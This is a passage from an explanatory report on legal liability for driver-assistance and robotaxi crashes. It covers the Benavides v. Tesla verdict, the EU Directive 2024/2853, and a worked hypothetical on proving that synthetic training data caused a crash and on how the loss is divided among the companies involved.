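The best-known American verdict about driving software concerned driver assistance, not an ADS. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

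McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides' family. Their claims against Tesla for defective design and failure to warn went to trial, Claims Journal (2025) reported. According to WSHB, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their manufacturing-defect claim because they had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes one of the design claims that Judge Bloom allowed, which was that drivers could switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain (ODD), including on the two-lane road where the crash happened. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also covers Missy Cummings's expert opinions on how the car monitored its driver and when it triggered collision warnings and emergency braking.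 Cummings is a robotics professor who has criticised the use of simulated data to validate world models. But the ODD claim didn't depend on real or synthetic data, because the jury only had to consider whether Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, as Landes, in *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, reports. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists what the company was ordered to pay:

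| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, split between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33 per cent share, with McGee responsible for the other 67 per cent, so total losses were about $129 million. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

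Tesla argued that McGee was to blame. It asked the court to overturn the verdict, saying that letting the award stand would "chill innovation, harm road safety" (Fortune, 2025). Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeal court.

The appeal could also affect claims about automated cars. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the Chamber and other groups asked the court in July to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A separate monitor or an extra lidar might count as non-standard. Common practice is useful evidence of what is feasible and affordable, but if it alone determined their duty, carmakers could avoid liability by all leaving out the same safety feature.

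The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned or the punitive damages reduced (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, 2026). They argue that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, three times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in committee in March.

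Tesla has settled other cases before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports a confidential settlement in September over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim that Tesla had misrepresented the system. In June Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, also a driver-assistance system. That crash had led to a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

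Court rulings about cars with no human driver are still scarce, partly because companies settle these claims too. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. Settlements like this compensate the victim, but they don't show how a court would apply the tests of defect to a learned driving policy.

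A driverless case, unlike *Benavides*, would have no distracted person behind the wheel to take two thirds of the blame. The company might still blame another driver or the victim.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products, including cars, placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier cars stay under the old rules, but a software update that changes a car substantially may bring it under the new ones, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

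Member countries must put the directive into their own law, and victims normally sue under that law. Germany's government introduced its bill in February and planned for it to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). The bill was still in parliament in June.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server. The robotaxi's manufacturer is liable for the whole car, including the driving policy it bought from another company. The developer of that policy is also liable if a defect in the policy made the car defective. If either company is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer. A company that builds robotaxis only for its own fleet counts as a manufacturer. But an operator that only buys the cars isn't normally liable under the directive, so a claim against it would depend on national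 law, such as Germany's keeper liability.

The victim can demand full compensation from any liable company, even if someone else, such as another driver, also helped cause the injury. If several companies are liable, they can then argue about how to divide the cost. Under this rule, if a European court had found Tesla liable for the Key Largo crash, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation, not 33 per cent of it. It might then have tried to recover some of the money from McGee. Liability can still fall if the injured person was at fault.

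A developer that supplies a defective policy has a defence if the fault lies in the car's design or in the carmaker's instructions. For example, a developer that trained its policy for cameras on the roof could argue that the policy failed because the carmaker put them behind the windscreen. The position of a company that supplied only simulated training scenes is less certain, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product.

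Under EU law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This test resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the court considers what the public is *entitled* to expect rather than what the victim expected. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains in its recitals that a manufacturer can't make a dangerous product safe by listing its dangers in a warning. The victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design.

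So the woman in the dark coat could begin with what the car did, arguing that the public is entitled to expect a robotaxi to stop for a visible pedestrian and that an approval standard based on a careful and competent driver supports this. The company might reply that no car can avoid every collision. That would be a good point if she had stepped out 5 metres in front of the car, but then the training data would probably not have made a difference either.

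One victim's case may also help other victims. The recitals would let a court find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Courts haven't yet decided how this applies to software. But if a version of a driving policy fails to recognise dark coats in one car, it probably does so in every similar car that runs it.

### Updates and unknown risks

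A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a product probably wasn't defective when it went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. If an update like Waymo's of August 2025 led to a child being injured in Europe, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that its cars had stopped properly for school buses beforehand.

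Missing updates can be harder to judge. Suppose the developer learns that its simulated coats are too bright and releases a better driving policy only to new cars. The better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. But if the old one was unsafe without the update, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the car met the standards in force when it was sold. An owner who refuses to install an available update may receive less compensation if injured as a result.

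The development-risk defence may be the most important one for synthetic data. Under it, a company isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have had access to, so the company can't rely on its own ignorance.

The defence should fail for the dark coats, because engineers could have measured how real coats reflect headlights and compared the results with the simulator. A company would have a better argument about an event that nobody had recorded, such as an unusual kind of flood that caused errors in its lidar data. Even then, the victim could reply that researchers have long known about the sim-to-real gap, and that a track test with water would have revealed the problem. Courts will have to decide whether the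 defence fails whenever engineers could have found the defect, or only if they also had some reason to look for it.

A robotaxi company usually keeps control of its cars for years through updates, so it has to keep up with what others discover during that time. If a university publishes a study in 2028 that reveals a problem with simulated coats, the company can't defend a crash in 2029 by showing that nobody knew of the problem when the car entered service. Member countries may also exclude this defence for particular types of product, and those that already excluded it under the old law may keep doing so.

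In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on negligence. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that a careless use of AI had caused their injury. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying that it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own rules. This shouldn't matter much for most people hit by an automated car, because they can use product liability or claim from the owner's insurer.

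### Is approval a defence?

The car's approval doesn't affect a victim's claim under Germany's keeper liability or Britain's insurer scheme. The keeper or insurer has to pay even if the car passed every test. Approval could matter when the insurer tries to recover the payment from the manufacturer, because that claim has to meet the ordinary rules of negligence or product liability.

Under the EU directive, a company can escape liability if legal requirements caused the defect, but not merely because it followed the rules. British product liability law has a similarly narrow defence. Suppose a regulation required every robotaxi to stop in its lane after a certain failure, and a lorry hit one that had done so. The manufacturer could argue that it had no choice. It couldn't argue this about the dark coats, because no rule made it train the car on unrealistic ones. An authority that accepted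 the simulated test results would have allowed the car on the road without requiring that training. Meeting safety rules can still help a company argue that its car was as safe as the public could expect.

China's draft traffic law would require automated vehicles to pass a test of whether they obey traffic rules, but it doesn't make passing a defence. It leaves liability for defective vehicles to other laws. China's Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger, but also refers to whether the product meets national safety standards where they exist. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a car that complies with GB 44721, the new standard for automated driving, isn't defective. Victims would fare badly if courts accepted this argument, since no standard can list every situation in which a learned policy might fail.

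Under US federal law, a company that complies with a vehicle safety standard can still be liable under the ordinary law of negligence and product defects. Some states give compliance more weight. In Florida, a product that meets a relevant government safety standard may be presumed not to be defective, though the victim can rebut the presumption. This currently does little to protect developers from claims over bad driving decisions, because the federal standards don't cover such decisions.

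That could change if NHTSA adopts the driving tests it is working on. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety equipment. A robotaxi company might argue that NHTSA had deliberately left it free to choose its sensors or its training data. The argument would be weak if the agency had only set a minimum level of performance, and stronger if it had explained why companies needed that freedom. The wording of a future test for stopping at a school bus could therefore affect what an injured child's family can claim.

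## How could synthetic training data be proved at fault, and who shares the loss?

As of early December 2026, no public court case, recall or official investigation appears to have blamed synthetic training data for a crash. Some recalls describe mistakes that bad training data could cause. In 2024 Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles because it could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024). In 2025 Rivian updated its software after its driver-assistance system misclassified a slow vehicle, Claims Journal reported. Neither account describes the data used to train the system.

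This is weak evidence that synthetic data has never contributed to a crash. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that testing companies varied a lot in how much detail they reported, and suggested that future reports include more detail on root causes. Settlements also keep causes private. An injured person can often win without mentioning the training data, so lawyers have had little reason to investigate it. For now, only a hypothetical case can show how the proof would work.

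### A wheelchair at dusk

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h at dusk hits a man pushing an empty wheelchair across the road. The car does not slow down before hitting him, and he did nothing wrong. His losses come to 2 million dollars or euros, depending on where the crash happens.

The robotaxi company built the car and runs the service, but it bought the driving policy from a developer. The developer had only 90 recordings of people pushing wheelchairs near a road, so it bought 12,000 generated scenes from a supplier. In every generated scene, the person waits at the kerb until the car has passed. In 30 of the 90 recordings, the person crosses in front of the car. Adding the generated scenes reduced the share of examples in which the person crosses from 1 in 3 to 30 in 12,090, or about 1 in 400.

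Investigators would start with the car's log. Suppose it shows that the car detected the man 60 metres away, predicted that he would wait, and kept going. Braking at 8 m/s², it could have stopped in about 12 metres, so neither the cameras nor the brakes were the problem. Lawyers used logs this way in the *Benavides* trial, where they said data and video showed that Autopilot had detected the parked vehicle but had not warned the driver (Fortune, 2025). The log of an end-to-end system may contain only images and commands, which would make the mistake much harder to identify.

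They could then replay the crash in simulation and change one thing at a time. If the simulated car slows for a man with a pram but never for a man with a wheelchair, even at noon, the wheelchair rather than the dusk explains why the car didn't slow.

Replays can mislead, though, because recorded vehicles repeat their original movements whatever the car being tested does. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving systems among recorded vehicles and again among simulated vehicles that reacted. With recorded vehicles, 39 to 47 per cent of drives ended in a collision, mostly because one of those vehicles ran into the tested car when that car had left its original path. Reactive traffic cut collisions of this kind from 195 to 9 in 656 pairs of drives, while the number of collisions that were the driving system's own fault did not change significantly. In an expert's replay, a car with a better policy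 might therefore brake for the wheelchair and be hit by the recorded car behind.

A world model could generate what the camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists liability assessment as one use, but stresses that the answer has to be about the event that really happened, not just a plausible one. A world model trained on the supplier's scenes might instead generate a plausible man who stops at the kerb. Without a log, investigators would have to reconstruct the crash from official reports, and *TRACE* (2026) notes that some entries in these reports are subjective and often incomplete.

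A replay can reveal the policy's mistake but not where the policy learned it. To find the source, investigators would search the training set. Finding 30 crossings in 12,090 scenes would be evidence against the supplier, but it wouldn't prove that the data caused the mistake. The policy might have failed for another reason, such as a reward that discouraged braking. The search is easy if the developer kept the dataset records that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. If the developer generated scenes during training and didn't save them, investigators would first have to recreate them exactly.

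### Training the policy again

The most direct test is to retrain the policy on changed data, keep everything else the same, and put each new policy through the replayed crash. But training involves chance, for example in the network's starting values, so the same data can produce different policies. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that attribution should predict a range of outcomes. Suppose a policy has an even chance of failing whichever data it learns from. If experts train one policy on the original data and one on corrected data, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the first fails and the second passes, even though the data made no difference.

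The experts therefore need several training runs for each version of the data. Here are two results they might get:

| Training data | Failures in 10 runs, result A | Failures in 10 runs, result B |
|---|---|---|
| As the developer used it | 9 | 9 |
| Without the bought-in scenes | 2 | 8 |
| With the bought-in scenes corrected, so that a third of people cross | 1 | 1 |

In both results, correcting the scenes reduces the failures from nine to one, a difference that chance would produce only about once in 900 times. Who looks responsible depends on the middle row, where the policy was trained without the scenes. In result A, the policy does better without them, so the scenes caused the mistake. In result B, it fails without them too, because 90 recordings were too few to learn from. The scenes then did no harm but failed to help, and the supplier is much easier to blame if it had promised that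 they would help.

Result A is realistic. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, compared three end-to-end systems trained only on real driving with the same systems trained on real driving plus a large set of synthetic scenes. Adding the synthetic scenes raised each system's average score, but made the systems do worse in 32, 45 or 51 per cent of the test scenes, depending on the system.

The study also gives the supplier a possible defence. The researchers estimated how much each of 208,413 synthetic scenes helped or harmed each system, and the estimates for different systems were barely correlated, at 0.03 to 0.11. Scenes that harmed this developer's policy might therefore have helped another customer's, so the supplier could argue that the fault lay in how the developer used them. For the same reason, an expert who can't get the developer's policy and retrains a public one instead will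 prove very little.

### Tracing the mistake to particular scenes

Data-attribution methods estimate how each training example affected a network without retraining it. Many use influence functions. For a training scene z and the crash scene c, the score is

∇L(c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L measures the network's error on a scene, and ∇L is the direction of change in the network's weights that would increase that error fastest. H describes how the average error over all the training data curves around the trained weights. A negative score means that removing scene z would probably have reduced the error in the crash scene and made the car more likely to slow down.

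The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average error, which is rarely true of large networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on language models. They trained models with and without text that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether the method could find that text. The examples it picked were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. In the robotaxi case, the method might pick scenes with prams, or scenes at dusk with no wheelchair.

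The scores can also be unstable. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when the same training data was reordered. Checking the scores properly requires retraining the model, which the methods are meant to avoid. For *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained a small language model 2,550 times to measure the effects of 50 examples.

Attribution works better for large groups of scenes. Xu and colleagues sorted their synthetic scenes by estimated value into five groups of about 40,000 and retrained one system without each group in turn. Removing either of the two lowest-rated groups raised the system's average score, and removing the highest-rated group lowered it the most. But removing a low-rated group still made the system do drastically worse in 310 to 418 test scenes, compared with 411 for the highest-rated group. A method that accurately predicts how such large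 groups affect the average score may therefore be little help in explaining a single crash.

In a very simple driving agent, a decision can be traced to specific training experiences. *D'BEAST* (2026) examined 47 decisions by an agent that looks up its choices in a table of situations and actions. For every decision, it found a group of bad training experiences whose removal changed the decision, and for 25 of them, removing one experience was enough. In one example, driving straight on had taken the agent off the road in training episode 435, which reduced the value of that choice from 41.65 to 32.53. A neural network has no such table, and each training example adjusts weights that the network also uses in many other situations.

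Engineers can also ask a language model to suggest the cause of a failure. In an example from *CorrectAD* (2025), the suggested cause is an overcast sky that made the road markings hard to see, and the remedy is more training scenes with dim light and unclear markings. Such suggestions may help engineers decide what to try, but even a plausible one doesn't prove what caused the failure.

In United States federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury, and may consider the method's known error rate. Results from ten training runs on each version of the data would have a fair chance of being admitted. An influence score alone probably wouldn't, though it could help experts choose which scenes to correct before retraining.

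### The other causes

Even if retraining gives result A, the companies can point to other causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test plan | The developer tested people crossing with prams but never with wheelchairs. | Developer |
| No monitor | The car's lidar tracked the man into the road, but no separate system checked the planned path against it. | Robotaxi company |
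| Operational design domain (ODD) too wide | The company ran the service past a clinic at dusk at 50 km/h. | Robotaxi company |

Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened but for the act in question. Here, better scenes, a better test, a monitor or a lower speed limit might each have saved the man. An injury can have several legal causes, so the other causes don't clear the supplier. But the supplier has a strong argument that the developer deserves most of the blame, because the developer could have looked through the scenes before training and noticed that nobody crossed in them.

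The but-for test fails when two causes were each enough on their own. Suppose the developer had also made 12,000 scenes in its own simulator, and everyone waited at the kerb in those too. Correcting only one set might not change how the policy drives, so neither set would count as a cause under the test. Under the NESS test, which *AUDITA* (2026) applies to failures involving several AI agents, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each set of scenes meets this standard, because it would have been enough without the other. To check this, the experts would have to retrain the policy with both sets corrected.

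### Who can get the evidence?

In the United States, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, as long as the request is proportionate. According to *The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025), a review of machine learning and liability in construction, courts permit broad requests for source code, validation studies and internal documents. They may also let experts examine whether the training data introduced errors. The man's lawyers could subpoena the supplier even if they weren't suing it. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets and can penalise a company for destroying evidence it should have kept.

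Discovery can be slow and expensive, especially if a company resists. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses Tesla of trying to hide crash data from a court. Without the evidence, a negligence claim may fail. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can make the facts so unclear that an injured person can't prove negligence, even when it seems someone must have made a mistake.

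Many EU countries have had much more limited disclosure rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 9 of the European Union's Directive 2024/2853 extends them for product liability. Once the man has enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the defendant must disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, this includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying its evidence. A court could therefore order the developer to count the scenes in which someone crosses, instead of handing over 12,000 files.

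But a robotaxi company that bought a finished driving policy may never have had the training data. If the man sues only that company, whether he can get the scenes from the developer or the supplier depends on national law, because the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties.

Article 10 makes the claim easier to prove. A court must presume that the car was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose evidence as required, if the car didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the man proves a defect and his injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

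If the case is so complex that the man still faces excessive difficulties in proving it despite the disclosure, he needs to show only that the car was *likely* to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such difficulties and say that he doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example with its own retraining results.

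The presumptions concern the car, so they can help the man win without proof that the scenes were at fault. The companies would then have to argue about the scenes among themselves, perhaps without the help of those presumptions. Article 14 leaves claims between liable companies to national law. An insurer that has paid the man may be better placed, because Article 5 allows someone who has taken over an injured person's rights to claim under the directive.

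### The safety case in court

Suppose the developer's safety case contains this defeater, written eight months before the crash: "No generated scene shows a person crossing with a wheelchair. Risk accepted until the next data purchase." The man's lawyer would show it to the jury as proof that the developer knew about the danger and sold the driving policy anyway. In the United States, that could support punitive damages as well as a negligence claim.

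The same entry could help a developer that had done more about the problem. For instance, the developer might have tested the car with a wheelchair on a track, told the robotaxi company to drive slowly near clinics and set a date for correcting the scenes. A jury might then decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

In 2023, a jury heard a case over a Tesla crash that killed the driver and seriously injured two passengers. The passengers' lawyer showed jurors an internal Tesla safety analysis from 2017 that identified "incorrect steering command" as a defect, Insurance Journal reported. The jury still found for Tesla.

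In EU product liability, reasonable care is not a defence, so careful records help the developer less than they would in a negligence claim. If the developer had recorded the defect as a defeater in its safety case, it would also find it almost impossible to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

Companies may react by recording fewer doubts. That would make their cars less safe, and it might not help much in court, because a lawyer could ask why nobody had checked such an obvious gap. The law offers some protection to companies that fix problems after a crash. In US federal courts, the man generally couldn't use the developer's later correction to prove that the old policy was defective. An EU court may consider a recall, but a recall doesn't prove a defect by itself.

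### Is a dataset a product?

For the supplier to be strictly liable to the man or his insurer, the scenes usually have to count as a product. American courts faced a similar question about airport approach charts. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co* recounts how a Bonanza Airlines plane crashed near Las Vegas, killing everyone on board, while its crew was using a chart made by Jeppesen. The airline's insurer, Aetna, paid the families' claims and then brought a product liability claim against Jeppesen, and the court treated the chart as a product.

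Other courts agreed. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen*, a 1983 case about a private flight, the court emphasised that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts, and said that data supplied as an individually tailored service might be treated differently. *Brocklesby v. United States* concerned a crash near Cold Bay, Alaska. Jeppesen argued that the error came from the government's data, but Judge Beezer upheld the jury's verdict against the company. A supplier of generated scenes might likewise be unable to excuse a mistake by blaming the recordings its world model was trained on.

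Courts have treated books differently. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because strict liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. He compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software might be similar if it fails to do what it was designed for.

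Generated scenes are more like charts than books because they are technical, the supplier can sell many copies, and nobody reads them for their ideas. But a pilot follows a chart in flight, whereas the scenes are never in the car, and the developer decides how to train on them. Scenes made to one customer's specification also resemble the tailored service mentioned in *Saloomey*. No court appears to have decided whether training data is a product. Ready-made catalogue scenes have a reasonable chance of counting as one, and a simulator has a better chance because it is software.

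EU law is also unclear on whether the scenes count as a component of the car. Article 4 of the directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected to it. The definition includes raw materials. The man's lawyer could compare the scenes to flour in a loaf of bread, which is an ingredient even though nobody can take it out. But the developer installed only the network's weights in the car, not the scenes. Recital 13 also says that information is not a product and that product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files.

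A supplier of fixed scenes is probably outside the directive. The lawyer could argue that the scenes are a component even if they aren't a product, since the definition of a component also includes some digital services. But Article 8 makes the component's manufacturer liable, and Article 4 defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. The man could still sue the supplier for negligence under national law. This would change if the supplier's own network ended up in the car, as it could with the driving policy NVIDIA built from OmniDreams, because that network would be software inside the product.

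American law adds another hurdle, the component-supplier rule. A company that makes a part is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the company played a substantial role in fitting it into the final product's design and this made the product defective. Scenes sold as "people waiting at the kerb" would be exactly what the supplier promised, but the same scenes sold as "typical wheelchair behaviour" would look defective. If the supplier's engineers had helped the developer decide how to mix the scenes with real recordings, the supplier could be liable even for accurately labelled scenes.

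### Contracts and insurance

A contract can move the loss from one company to another, but Article 15 of the directive explicitly prevents it from limiting the claim of a pedestrian who never signed it.

Free tools give developers very little protection. The CARLA simulator's code is under the MIT License, which gives no warranty and excludes its authors' liability. NVIDIA's licence for its Cosmos world models, released in 2025, also requires users to cover NVIDIA's losses if someone else brings a claim over their use of a model or its output. A developer that trained on scenes generated by a Cosmos model might therefore have to pay NVIDIA's legal costs as well as its own.

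A developer that pays for scenes can negotiate for better terms, such as a warranty that people in the scenes cross the road about as often as real people do, and an indemnity against injury claims. The supplier will probably want to cap what it owes. If the scenes cost $150,000 and the cap equals the price, the developer can recover at most that much of a $2 million loss.

The EU directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software company. The rule covers software components, so it might not protect a small company that sells only scenes.

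A liable company's ability to pay depends partly on its insurance, and a small supplier could have a gap in its cover. Technology companies' insurance against professional mistakes often excludes bodily injury, while general liability insurance covers injury but may exclude professional services. The supplier should check which policy, if any, would pay if its synthetic scenes contributed to a crash.

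*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes how hard it is to prove each company's share when one supplies training data, others train and fine-tune the model and another deploys it. It mentions pooled insurance, which nuclear operators pay into, as one alternative. Robotaxi companies could pay into a similar fund for every mile their cars drive. The fund would then compensate the man without anyone having to prove which scenes had led the car to predict that he would wait. However, developers would have less reason to check their data unless careful ones paid less.

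### Who pays for the wheelchair crash?

Suppose the retraining gives result A, and the supplier had sold its scenes as typical behaviour. The main steps would probably go like this:

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Was the car defective? | Probably. **Contested:** whether jurors may rely on ordinary expectations of a robotaxi. | Probably. If proof is too difficult, showing that a defect is likely may be enough. |
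| Did the defect injure the man? | Yes, according to the log and the replay. | Yes, and the court may presume it. |
| Did the scenes cause the defect? | Probably. **Contested:** whether the retraining evidence is reliable, and how much blame belongs to the developer. | Probably, but this matters mainly between the companies. **Contested:** the same points. |
| Is the supplier strictly liable to the man? | Possibly. **Contested:** whether the scenes are a product. | Probably not. **Contested:** whether the scenes are a component. |
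| Can the developer recover money from the supplier? | Yes, up to the cap. **Contested:** whether "typical" was a binding promise. | The same, under national contract law. |

In the United States, the result also depends on state law. Some states let the man collect the full amount from any one liable company, while others make each company pay only its own share. These rules are complicated enough that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, made participants pass practice problems on them before filling in a verdict form.

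Suppose each company pays only its share, and the jury assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the robotaxi company, 40 per cent to the developer and 20 per cent to the supplier. Some states, including Florida, let jurors assign fault to a company that nobody has sued. If the man sued only the robotaxi company and the developer, he would receive $1.6 million and lose the supplier's $400,000. The training data could therefore cost him money even if he never mentioned it, because the defendants would have good reason to bring it up. His lawyer should consider suing the supplier too, although that claim is less certain.

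In the EU, the man could claim the full €2 million from either the robotaxi company or the developer. Suppose the robotaxi company pays, a national court divides the loss equally between it and the developer, and the developer recovers €150,000 from the supplier. The robotaxi company would end up paying €1 million, the developer €850,000 and the supplier €150,000. But if the court decided the scenes were a defective component, the man could claim the whole €2 million from the supplier, and the cap in the supplier's contract wouldn't apply to him. The supplier would then have to try to recover most of the money from the other two companies.
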